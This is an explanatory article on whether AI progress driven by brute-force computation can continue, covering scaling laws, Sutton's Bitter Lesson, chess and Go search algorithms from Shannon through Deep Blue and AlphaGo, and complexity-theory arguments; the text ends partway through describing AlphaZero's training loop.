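# Whether AI progress driven by brute-force computation can continue, and what would have to replace it

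## Brute force in AI and the argument that it must run out

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs improve either when their designers find a better method or when they run the existing one with more computation. *Brute force* means getting better results mainly by using more computation on a fixed, general method. Researchers have argued for some seventy years about how far this can go. Many have held that brute force must reach a limit, after which progress will need new methods. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argued instead that general methods that use ever more computation work best in the long run.

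The disagreement matters to AI forecasters because extending recent progress into the future assumes that computation will keep growing as it has, or that something else will replace that growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computation used for the largest AI models is growing about fivefold a year.

### Two forms of brute force

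One form is *search*, which means examining possible sequences of moves or steps to choose among them. In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves in an average position. This average number of choices at each step is called the *branching factor*. A chess program that looks two moves ahead, one by each side, faces about 35 × 35 = 1,225 sequences, and one that looks four moves ahead faces about 1.5 million. A faster machine or more time is enough to let the program look further, without any new idea about chess. Computer scientists sometimes reserve the phrase "brute-force search" for programs that check every candidate. In the debate about AI, the phrase also covers programs that skip hopeless moves, if their strength comes mainly from looking at more positions.

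The other form is training a larger model on more data. A language model, for example, learns to predict text. It contains a great many numbers, called parameters, which the training procedure alters slightly whenever a prediction is wrong. A developer who wants a better model can keep the design and double both the number of parameters and the amount of text. The calculation needed for training grows roughly with the product of the two, so the new model takes about four times as much as the old one. Bengio and colleagues report that training datasets have grown from billions to trillions of data points.

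### How to count computation

*Compute* is the amount of calculation used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetical steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *Training compute* is what a developer uses once, to build a model. *Inference compute* is what the finished system uses each time it works on a problem. A traditional chess program, with hand-written rules for judging positions, uses almost all of its compute at inference. For language models, the emphasis was for years on training, and by 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Lawmakers also focused on training compute. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* points out that the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

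That measure is now incomplete. Many recent language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Bengio and colleagues report that these models do better on hard mathematics and science questions when they have more compute for those steps. A developer can therefore apply brute force during training, while the model is answering, or both.

Better methods complicate the count. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that reaches the same performance with less compute. *Effective compute* combines the two sources of improvement in one number:

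effective compute = actual compute × gain in efficiency from algorithmic progress

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as those of a reference year. The effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, because a developer with the older methods would need that much to match the result.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, describes two problems with this formula. The first is that part of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better training data. The second, more awkward problem is that the gain in efficiency can vary with the amount of compute. One set of experiments compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient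 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Because its advantage grew with compute, the contributions of compute and methods can't be separated as cleanly as multiplying them would imply.

### The Elo rating

Much of the oldest evidence about brute force comes from games, where the usual measure of strength is the *Elo rating*, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. On this scale the difference between two players predicts the expected score between them, with a win counting as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, give the formula that the American federation uses. If D is a player's lead in rating points, then

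expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player with a lead of 242 points has an expected score of about 80%, because 242/400 is 0.605, 10^(−0.605) is about 0.248, and 1/1.248 is about 0.80. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%. The constant 400 comes partly from an earlier convention. According to course notes from the University at Buffalo, the federation already treated 200 points as the width of a class of players, and Elo wanted a lead of one class to mean a score of roughly 75%.

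On this scale, each additional 120 points of lead roughly doubles the odds, so a lead of 120 points corresponds to odds of about two to one, 240 points to four to one, and 360 points to eight to one. A program that gained 120 points from every doubling of its compute would therefore double its odds against a fixed opponent each time, but its expected score against that opponent would rise by less each time, from 67% to 80% to 89%. Such a program shows diminishing returns when measured by expected score but not when measured by rating. Ratings also have meaning only relative to the other players in the same pool, so points from different rating lists are not interchangeable.

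### The argument for a limit

The case that brute force must run out has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Each further gain of a given size costs a multiple of the compute that the last one cost.
2. Compute cannot go on multiplying at the present rate.
3. Improvements within the present methods cannot make up the difference.
4. So progress slows, unless new methods arrive.

Premise 1 gets unexpected support from the developers of large models, who plan their spending around much the same regularity. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts performance from compute, model size or amount of data. Bengio and colleagues report that ten times the training compute brings a roughly predictable improvement, and that this has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. That is encouraging for investors, but it also means that three equal improvements take a thousand times the compute,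 and six take a million times. The pattern is observed, not mathematically guaranteed, and at scales nobody has tried, the improvement could be larger or smaller than predicted.

The second premise is mostly arithmetic. Growing fivefold each year for five years multiplies compute by 3,125. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs already cost about $500 million in compute alone, so at constant prices an equivalent run five years later would cost more than $1.5 trillion. The actual cost would be lower because chips get cheaper, and Bengio and colleagues judge that growth at the present rate is technically feasible until around 2030. Few people would argue that fivefold growth can continue forever, and the dispute is over when it will slow and how sharply.

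The argument depends mostly on premise 3, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, actual compute grows fivefold a year, and methods become three times as efficient each year. Bengio and colleagues take this threefold figure from past data and give a range of two to six. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year. If actual compute stopped growing but methods kept improving at the same rate, yearly progress would fall to log 3/log 15, or about 41%, of its former rate. To avoid any slowdown, methods would have to become fifteen times as efficient each year.

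This calculation probably overstates how much the methods contribute. If their advantage grows with scale, as in the comparison of the transformer with the LSTM, some of the threefold yearly gain would disappear once compute stopped growing. Some efficiency gains also reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of performance without raising the highest level. The clearest case is *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one that has already been trained. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capability with only 3% of its training compute.

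The argument also depends on what counts as an improvement "within" a method. If every successful improvement counts as a new method, the conclusion is true by definition and predicts nothing. If only abandoning neural networks counts as new, the argument is bold and easier to refute. One workable test is how an improvement changes the relation between compute and performance. Changes that save a constant factor at every scale are improvements within a method. A change is more plausibly a new method if it makes performance rise faster with each multiple of compute. By that test the transformer was a new method, and the argument, made before it appeared, would have been correct that one was needed.

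The conclusion is that progress will slow, though not necessarily stop. In one of four scenarios that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) prepared for 2030, however, progress does stall. Bengio and colleagues compare this stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Any one of several causes could produce the stall, including smaller returns from larger training runs, a shortage of compute, a fall in investment and a lack of major breakthroughs in methods.

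### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton drew a different lesson from the same seventy years. His central claim is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because the price of computation keeps falling. Researchers tend to work as though their compute were fixed, in which case the obvious way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge of the subject. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more compute becomes available. Built-in knowledge helps at first, then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a rival approach that uses more search or learning. The lesson is bitter because researchers had a personal stake in the approach that lost.

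The essay has four main examples. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game were dismayed, and replied that brute force might have won this time but was not a general strategy. Their reply is an early form of the argument that brute force must run out. The same thing happened in the board game Go about twenty years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, starting with a competition in the 1970s. In computer vision, neural networks displaced programs that looked for edges and other hand-chosen features.

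Methods matter in Sutton's argument, though people often take him to be saying that only the size of the computer does. He praises search and learning because they keep improving as compute grows, and most of his examples depend on an invention, such as statistical models of speech, learning by self-play, or networks with a structure suited to images. He advises researchers to build systems that can make discoveries themselves instead of building in what humans have discovered.

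The two positions overlap, since Sutton would accept that a given approach can level off, and the argument for a limit is compatible with new methods restarting progress. They differ on what those methods will be. Critics of brute force have usually expected programs with more human understanding built in, while Sutton expects programs that make better use of still more compute. Sutton's explanation also depends on compute continuing to get cheaper, which is in some tension with premise 2.

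Michael Nielsen, a self-described non-expert outsider, raised several objections to Sutton's essay. The 1997 chess program was a hybrid that combined search with roughly 8,000 features for judging positions, many of them from expert knowledge. In some scientific problems, such as simulations in particle physics, learning seems to need far more data and compute unless researchers build in the known symmetries. For factoring large numbers, human insight into algorithms has achieved more than faster chips have. The most important objection for forecasting is that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. Even if Sutton is entirely right about the long run, hand-built knowledge could still be the better choice for the next decade. Nielsen expected the lesson to gradually apply less as the price of computation falls more slowly, but guessed that a further millionfold improvement might still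 come over several decades.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Arguments about brute force often go wrong because people answer one question with evidence about another.

Whether returns diminish depends on how much AI improves when compute grows by a given multiple. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) records the prediction by Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. That prediction could be right even if compute were free. The answer also depends on how improvement is measured, as the Elo example showed, and a technical gain may not be worth its price. OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4.5 although, according to Bengio and colleagues, its improvement was in line with the scaling laws.

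Whether growth in compute must slow depends on money, chips and electricity. Developers could become unable to afford the next large increase even if returns to compute held steady. Poor returns could also slow that growth, since disappointing products would discourage investors. But a shortage of power stations is not evidence that making models larger has stopped improving them.

New methods may themselves depend on large amounts of compute, though people who call for new ideas often assume they would not. In an analysis of efficiency, OpenAI described a pattern in which a new capability typically takes a lot of compute at first and much less afterwards. Epoch AI suggests that training language models on human feedback, or training them to reason step by step, would probably have been wasted effort on a model as small as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Both became important in much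 larger models. Researchers may also need large experiments to find out which ideas work, because many that look good in small trials fail in big ones. Some methods may still do well on little compute, but Epoch AI thinks they are probably hard to find. If new methods do need large amounts of compute, a slowdown in compute growth would also delay the methods meant to make up for it.

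## Theoretical arguments about the cost of search

The first premise of the argument for a limit is that each gain requires a multiple of the compute used for the last one. For search, this follows from counting the possibilities to be searched, and critics of AI have relied on that count since the 1960s.

### Shannon's calculation

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950), the founder of information theory, estimated how many sequences of moves are possible in chess. He assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives 10^120 sequences. He calculated that a machine examining a million sequences a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. (The true figure is nearer 10^106 years, but the search is infeasible either way.) Shannon also considered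 a table listing the best move for every possible position. He estimated that it would need about 10^43 entries, far fewer than the number of sequences because many sequences lead to the same position, but such a table was equally impractical.

A practical program therefore has to stop searching early and estimate who is ahead. Shannon proposed a scoring formula that counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and for the number of moves available.

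Shannon then distinguished *Type A* programs, which examine every move to a fixed depth, from *Type B* programs, which examine only promising moves and follow each line until the position is quiet enough to score.

Shannon favoured Type B because a Type A program would be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions, which takes more than 16 minutes at a million a second. The program would also stop at its fixed depth even in the middle of an exchange. If the last move it examined was a queen capturing a queen, it would score the position as a queen ahead, although the opponent was about to recapture. Human players seemed to examine far fewer positions. In one experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master thinking aloud considered just 16 lines of play and 44 positions. Shannon concluded that "a little selection goes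 a long way" because the possibilities multiply a thousandfold at every move.

An early chess program by Alex Bernstein reduced its search by considering only seven moves at each of four steps, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy*. That made 7^4 = 2,401 sequences, compared with about 1.5 million for a full search. Shannon warned that such a program may discard a good move that looks bad, since a move that leaves a piece open to capture is often very strong.

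### Minimax

Both kinds of program choose a move by *minimax*, a procedure which assumes that the opponent will always make the best reply. If high scores are good for White and it is White's turn, the steps are:

1. List White's moves, Black's replies to each, and so on to the chosen depth.
2. Score the positions at the end of every line.
3. Wherever Black is to move, keep the lowest score among the choices, because Black will pick that one.
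4. Wherever White is to move, keep the highest.
5. Work backwards in this way to the present position, and play the move with the highest score.

In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions. If Black always chooses its best reply, White's three moves score +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

Chess programmers measure depth in half-moves (one move by one side). With *b* choices at each step and a depth of *d* half-moves, minimax has to score *b*^*d* positions.

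### Alpha-beta pruning

*Alpha-beta pruning* always finds a move as good as the one minimax finds, but skips positions that cannot affect the choice. In Shannon's example, suppose the program has calculated that White's first move guarantees +1. If the first reply it examines to the second move leads to −7, Black can hold that move to −7 or lower. This is worse than +1, so the program can skip the other two replies. If the first reply to the third move leads to −6, the program can skip the other two replies there as well, and it scores five positions instead of nine.

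In a deeper search, the program tracks two numbers. Alpha is the best score White can already guarantee, and beta is the lowest score to which Black can already hold White. Once alpha equals or exceeds beta, the program stops searching that line, because one of the players would never allow it.

How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it starts with the worst ones, it may save nothing. If it always tries the best move first, the number of positions falls from *b*^*d* to

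*b*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding *d*/2 up and down to a whole number. For three choices and two half-moves this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, as in the example. The total is roughly the square root of the full count, because one good reply is enough to reject a bad move. The program has to consider all the alternatives for only one side at a time, so the branching counts at about every second step. No program can order its moves perfectly, since that would mean knowing the best moves in advance. Real programs get part of the way by trying captures first, or by using the results of a shallower search.

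Shannon did not have alpha-beta pruning. Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* attributes early programmers' preference for Type B to the lack of this method and to de Groot's experiments. By the 1970s, faster machines and alpha-beta pruning had put Type A programs ahead. Shannon's argument against examining every move held for plain minimax, but not for a better algorithm that still considered every move.

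### What ten times the compute buys

Suppose a program examines 200 million positions a second, roughly the speed of the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and thinks for three minutes. It can examine 3.6 × 10^10 positions. The depth it reaches is

*d* = log(number of positions)/log(*b*)

With 35 moves per position, plain search reaches a depth of about 6.8 half-moves. Ideal pruning doubles this to about 13.7, though the exact formula gives slightly less. Ten times the compute adds about 0.65 half-moves (log 10/log 35) to plain search and about 1.3 to a search with ideal pruning.

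The *effective branching factor* is the number that, raised to the power of the search depth, gives the number of positions a program examines. Ideal pruning lowers it from 35 to the square root of 35, about 5.9. The last two rows show what programs with narrower searches than this would achieve.

| Effective branching factor | Depth reached with 3.6 × 10^10 positions | Depth added by ten times the compute |
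|---|---|---|
| 35 (plain search) | 6.8 half-moves | 0.65 |
| 5.9 (ideal alpha-beta pruning) | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 22.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 3.3 |

Lowering the branching factor multiplies the depth a search can reach, whereas more compute only adds to it. Plain search would need 36 billion times the compute to double its depth from 6.8 half-moves through hardware alone. Alpha-beta pruning also lets every later increase in compute add up to twice as much depth, which makes it a new method rather than just a refinement by the test suggested earlier.

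Even ideal pruning would not make perfect play possible in chess. It would reduce Shannon's estimate of 10^120 move sequences to about 10^60, which would still take about 10^44 years to search at 200 million a second.

### Combinatorial explosion as a case against AI

*Combinatorial explosion* is the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets larger. In the 1960s and 1970s, two critics made it part of a general case against AI research.

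The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was a consultant to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. His *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) described a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion by searching ahead and scoring positions. The same approach did worse in chess, where the number of possible move sequences grew exponentially, forcing programs to discard moves at every stage. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in 1960 the program he had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

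Dreyfus thought faster machines alone would not solve the problem. He argued that people rely on a background awareness that guides their attention, a sense of what is essential, and a tolerance for ambiguity, rather than on search, and that no digital program could reproduce these abilities. He divided intelligent activity into four types and accepted that two of them were programmable. He thought significant progress on the other two would have to await "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing model was the human brain.

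One of Dreyfus's own examples complicates this picture, because it shows that a better general procedure can make a difficult search easy without human-like insight. The Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon that used rules of thumb, proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic. A program by Hao Wang proved all 52 in under five minutes without them. Dreyfus counted this against the rules of thumb.

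Newell and Simon criticised the report vigorously, according to Brey (2001). Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Part of the quarrel was about conduct more than the cost of search, and Papert devoted a chapter to questions such as whether Simon had hidden the difficulties.

The other critic was James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who spent two months reviewing the field for Britain's Science Research Council. Lighthill (1973), in *Lighthill Report*, divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" category centred on building robots. He thought the case for a single field of AI depended on the bridge category, where progress had been the most disappointing. He attributed much of this to combinatorial explosion. The encyclopedia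 article *Lighthill report* summarises his argument that general methods soon took impractically long as problems grew, so programs needed detailed rules made for each problem. Lighthill rated chess programs no higher than human amateurs. He expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, the study of the nervous system would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the bridge category. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

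John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in a review of Lighthill's survey. He noted that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited many researchers but no specific papers. McCarthy mainly objected that Lighthill's three categories left out the central work of AI, which was to study problem solving independently of practical uses and of brains.

Dreyfus and Lighthill were right about the combinatorial explosion, and Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's ten-year prediction. But their own forecasts were poor. Lighthill's 25-year forecast period ended in 1998. By then a digital computer had beaten the world chess champion, in 1997, and researchers had not abandoned robots. Dreyfus's forecast holds up somewhat better, because the systems that eventually made progress on language and images were neural networks, which are loosely inspired by the brain. But they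 still run on digital computers, so the progress came from a new method rather than a new kind of machine.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

A more modern version of the argument comes from complexity theory, the study of how the cost of solving a problem grows with its size. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. The class NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, so that P would equal NP. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no polynomial-time method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem exactly.

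The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can be assigned values that satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition requires at least one of three stated facts about the variables to hold. Trying every assignment of *n* variables takes 2^*n* steps, so adding ten variables takes about a thousand times the compute. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that needs about 1.618^*n* steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on the length of the list. For 100 variables, this is over a billion times faster. As with alpha-beta pruning, the number of steps still grows exponentially, but more slowly.

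For years many theorists assumed that algorithms could improve only so far. The *exponential time hypothesis* held that every method for 3-SAT must take at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. In 2016 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow thought it unlikely that anyone would soon disprove a stronger version of this assumption (*The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, Computational Complexity). In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs, found by their AI models, that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly than *n*, although the number of steps is still far more than polynomial. Fortnow adds that the result gives nothing new for some other famous NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

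The discovery has made no difference to anyone who needs to solve such problems. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs people already use.

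Those existing programs are very good. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the problem's reputation as the standard example of worst-case hardness with its role as an essential practical tool. The complexity-theory blog GLL (2020) attributes this to most instances of such problems being easy. A worst-case result concerns the hardest inputs of each size, and inputs in practice are often much easier. Fortnow now finds few practical problems, apart from breaking codes, that would still need P to equal NP.

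Codebreaking is an exception because the designers of a code choose hard instances on purpose and a nearly correct key is normally useless. In many other tasks a good approximate answer is enough, though a guaranteed approximation can be hard to find too. One example is choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link touches a chosen point. Even if each point has at most three links, a fast method that always came within about 0.6% of the smallest possible number would prove that P equals NP, according to a result that Bill Gasarch cites in a Computational Complexity post on a new textbook (2026). This result also concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out a fast method that usually comes closer.

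Complexity theory describes how the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, but a chessboard always has 64 squares. A proof that chess becomes intractable as the board grows would therefore not show how well a program can play on a standard board.

### Which problems reward more compute

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, applies these ideas to present-day AI. It considers how AI might advance from the level of a typical human to well beyond that of large groups of experts. Genewein and colleagues expect the effect of scaling to depend on the class of problem. More compute alone does little for NP-hard problems, which people usually solve with heuristics (rules of thumb) and approximations. It also does little where progress depends on physical experiments that nobody can simulate accurately,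 because it can't make those experiments run faster. But if developers had a system as capable as a person, more compute would let them run millions of copies, each much faster than a human. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that this would not be a major advance, even if no single copy were any cleverer.

Genewein and colleagues cite chess engines as a case where more compute means more intelligence, but they also write that naive brute-force search fails in virtually every serious domain, "including chess". The two statements are consistent if more compute helps only after better methods have narrowed the search. In chess, pruning and good scoring do this. For other fields, they point to learned expectations about which options are promising and to simplified models of the problem. This supports Sutton's emphasis on methods that can use more compute, but it also means that the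 compute would achieve little without those methods.

They find the same problem in the most general theory of intelligence, AIXI, which describes an ideal agent mathematically as one that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Programs can approximate it and improve with more compute, but in brute-force versions each equal gain in intelligence takes far more resources than the last.

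Progress can still be steady when the compute it requires grows exponentially, as long as effective compute grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Whether this progress is slow depends on how much each step is worth. The compute needed for training grows differently from the compute needed to search a tree of moves. Researchers have had to measure that growth for language models, and they have found approximate power laws.

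The mathematics of search does not determine how much each extra move of depth improves play. Shannon could calculate that looking three moves ahead meant scoring a billion positions, but not how strong the resulting player would be. If each extra half-move of depth added 100 Elo points, then with ideal pruning every tenfold increase in compute would add about 130 points, without end. If instead the first extra half-move added 100 points, the next 50, the next 25, and so on, the total gain would stay below 200 points no matter how much compute was used. The tree of possible moves is the same in both cases, so only actual games can show which is closer to the truth.

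## The historical record of chess and Go programs

Deeper search eventually produced a chess program that beat the world champion. In Go, the same approach produced only weak players, and programs did not beat top professionals until researchers found other ways to use compute.

### Full-width search in chess

*Full-width search*, the approach of Shannon's Type A programs, is normally combined with alpha-beta pruning. The program that did most to establish it was called Chess and was written mainly by Larry Atkin and David Slate of Northwestern University. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, it won eight of the ten North American computer championships from 1970 to 1979, and the world computer championship in 1977.

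The early versions were selective, like Shannon's Type B. They picked promising moves with the same crude formula that scored positions at the end of the search, so they never looked further at a move that the formula scored low. In 1973 Slate and Atkin rewrote the program and, in their words, "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching, ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". The new version won its first tournament within months.

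The titles alone do not prove that full-width search was better, since the selective versions had won the previous three championships. The rewritten program also had other improvements. It searched one half-move deep, then two, then three, using each round to find a good order for trying moves in the next, and it stored the scores of positions to avoid searching them again. Better evidence comes from rival programmers who made the same switch. Cray Blitz, a later champion, also began as a selective program. Its programmers stopped discarding moves when they got a faster computer, because the time saved was often not worth the risk of missing a good move.

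These programs still played well below the level of the best humans. David Levy, a player one rank below grandmaster, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating the program Chess 4.7.

### Deep Blue

By 1990, experts disagreed about whether deeper search could go all the way. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, describes two opposing forecasts. Hans Berliner and colleagues, who had built the program HiTech, ran many games between versions of programs that searched to different depths. They concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not lead to world-championship play "in any foreseeable time". Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues had built Deep Thought, the first program to beat a grandmaster under normal tournament conditions. They predicted that a search of 14 or 15 half-moves, with some lines followed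 beyond 30, would reach a rating of 3400. (Grandmasters start at 2500, and the world champion Garry Kasparov peaked at 2851.)

Hsu's team then built Deep Blue at IBM. It lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and, after a major upgrade, won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. The machine combined 30 computers with 480 special chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives each chip's speed as 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so all 480 running at full speed would have examined about a billion, but chess programs rarely get the full benefit of extra processors. Hsu also calls speed a secondary aim in the chip's design, and Deep Blue's thousands of hand-made scoring features support this.

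The result fell between the two forecasts. One chart from 1998 shows Deep Blue with a search depth of about 13 half-moves and a rating of 2700 to 2750, well below the line that pointed to 3400. Berliner was wrong about the championship, but Deep Blue also had added chess knowledge, so it did not test his claim about depth alone. Six games are also very little evidence of which side was stronger. Regan estimated the players' strength from the quality of their moves and got 2850 for Deep Blue and only 2585 for Kasparov, with margins of error of 190 and 260 points. Later programs were clearly stronger than the best human players, and their ratings are now far above 3000.

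Those later programs owe much of their strength to choosing more carefully where to search deeply. They search unpromising moves to a smaller depth instead of discarding them. They also test whether the player could skip a turn and still be winning, in which case the position needs little further search. Regan reports that reduced depth for unpromising moves can bring the effective branching factor below 2, far lower than alpha-beta pruning alone can. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament with a performance rating of 2898. According to Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*, it examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed.

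### The stall in Go

In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) quotes the remark to illustrate how much harder Go seemed than chess.

One reason was the number of possible moves. Go players place stones on a 19 × 19 board, and after one move each there are about 130,000 possible positions, compared with 400 in chess. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves. At Deep Blue's speed, three minutes of search with ideal pruning would reach 8.8 half-moves ahead in Go, compared with 13.7 in chess. Ten times the compute would add only 0.8 half-moves in Go.

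The other reason was that nobody had a simple way to score a Go position. In chess, counting the pieces gives a program a useful estimate of who is ahead, because a player who is up a rook usually wins. Go stones are all alike, and the winner is the player who controls more of the board at the end. A large group of stones may be worthless if the opponent can eventually capture it, which can depend on a fight dozens of moves ahead. Experienced players judge this from the shape of the stones, but programmers could not turn that judgement into a quick formula. Without one, searching deeper helped little, because the program could not tell which of the positions it reached were good.

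Go programs improved slowly. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) describes a contest, held until 2000, in which the best program played strong young players and started with extra stones on the board. The number of extra stones a program needed to win fell from 17 to 13 in one year, then did not fall for three years. Grace found that Go programs improved by about one stone a year over the long run. They started so far behind that they were still weak after decades of progress at that rate.

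### Monte Carlo tree search

The stall ended in 2006 with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that scores a position by playing many games from it to the end. It works as follows:

1. The program starts at the current position and moves down a tree of positions it has already stored. At each step it chooses a move that has done well so far or that it has seldom tried.
2. When it reaches a position with an untried move, it plays that move and adds the new position to the tree.
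3. It finishes the game with random or nearly random moves for both sides. This is called a *playout*, and the rules of Go determine who won.
4. It records the win or loss at every position it passed through in the tree.
5. It repeats these steps thousands of times, and then plays the move it has tried most often.

In a common version, the program performs step 1 by choosing the move with the highest value of

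*w*/*n* + *c*√(ln *N*/*n*)

where *n* is the number of times it has tried the move, *w* is the number of those playouts it won, *N* is the total number of tries in that position, and *c* sets how much it explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and the program has made 100 tries. Move A has won 52 playouts out of 80, which gives 0.65 + 0.24 = 0.89. Move B has won 9 out of 20, which gives 0.45 + 0.48 = 0.93. The program tries B next, although B has won less often, because 20 playouts are too few to rule it out. If B keeps losing, its value falls and the program returns to A.

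This dealt with both of Go's difficulties. The program no longer needed a scoring formula, because it could count wins in finished games. It also spent most of its computation on the better moves, without permanently discarding the others. The method uses hardly any human knowledge of Go, and more compute improves it directly by allowing more playouts.

In 2008 the team behind MoGo, one of the first programs to use the method, took advantage of this by running the program on supercomputers. Grace describes tests in which each doubling of the number of playouts added roughly 100 Elo points, enough for a program to beat a copy of itself with half the compute about 65% of the time, though the gains shrank with further doublings. The quality of the program also mattered. MoGo played about as well with 64 playouts per move as FatMan, a weaker program, did with 1,024.

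Random playouts are a poor guide when a group of stones can survive only through one exact sequence of moves, because random play rarely finds it. Programs of this type reached strong amateur level, but for nine years none beat a professional without extra stones.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks to guide it. The company first trained a *policy network* on about 30 million positions from human games to predict which move a strong player would choose. The network then improved by playing against versions of itself. Those games supplied the training data for a *value network*, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position.

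During a game, the policy network told the search which moves deserved attention. In place of the formula above, AlphaGo chose the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*N*/(1 + *n*)

where *Q* is the average result of the move so far and *P* is the probability that the policy network gave it. A move that the network considered likely therefore got many early tries, and an unlikely one got few unless its results were good. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo scored it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout.

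AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015. In 2016, 19 years after Hut's remark, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov, assuming about 75 times as many processors, each about 100 times better. The estimate is rough because DeepMind's exact hardware is not known.

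In 2017 DeepMind did away with the human games. AlphaGo Zero, and its more general successor AlphaZero, used a single network that gave both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner. Training went round a loop:

1. The network starts with random settings and plays games against itself, using tree search to choose each move. There are no random playouts.
2. DeepMind's training procedure adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the choices the search made. If the network gave a move 10% and the search spent 40% of its tries on that move, the procedure pushes the 10% towards 40%.
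3. The procedure also adjusts the estimate of the winner to fit the actual results of the games.
4. The improved network guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from.

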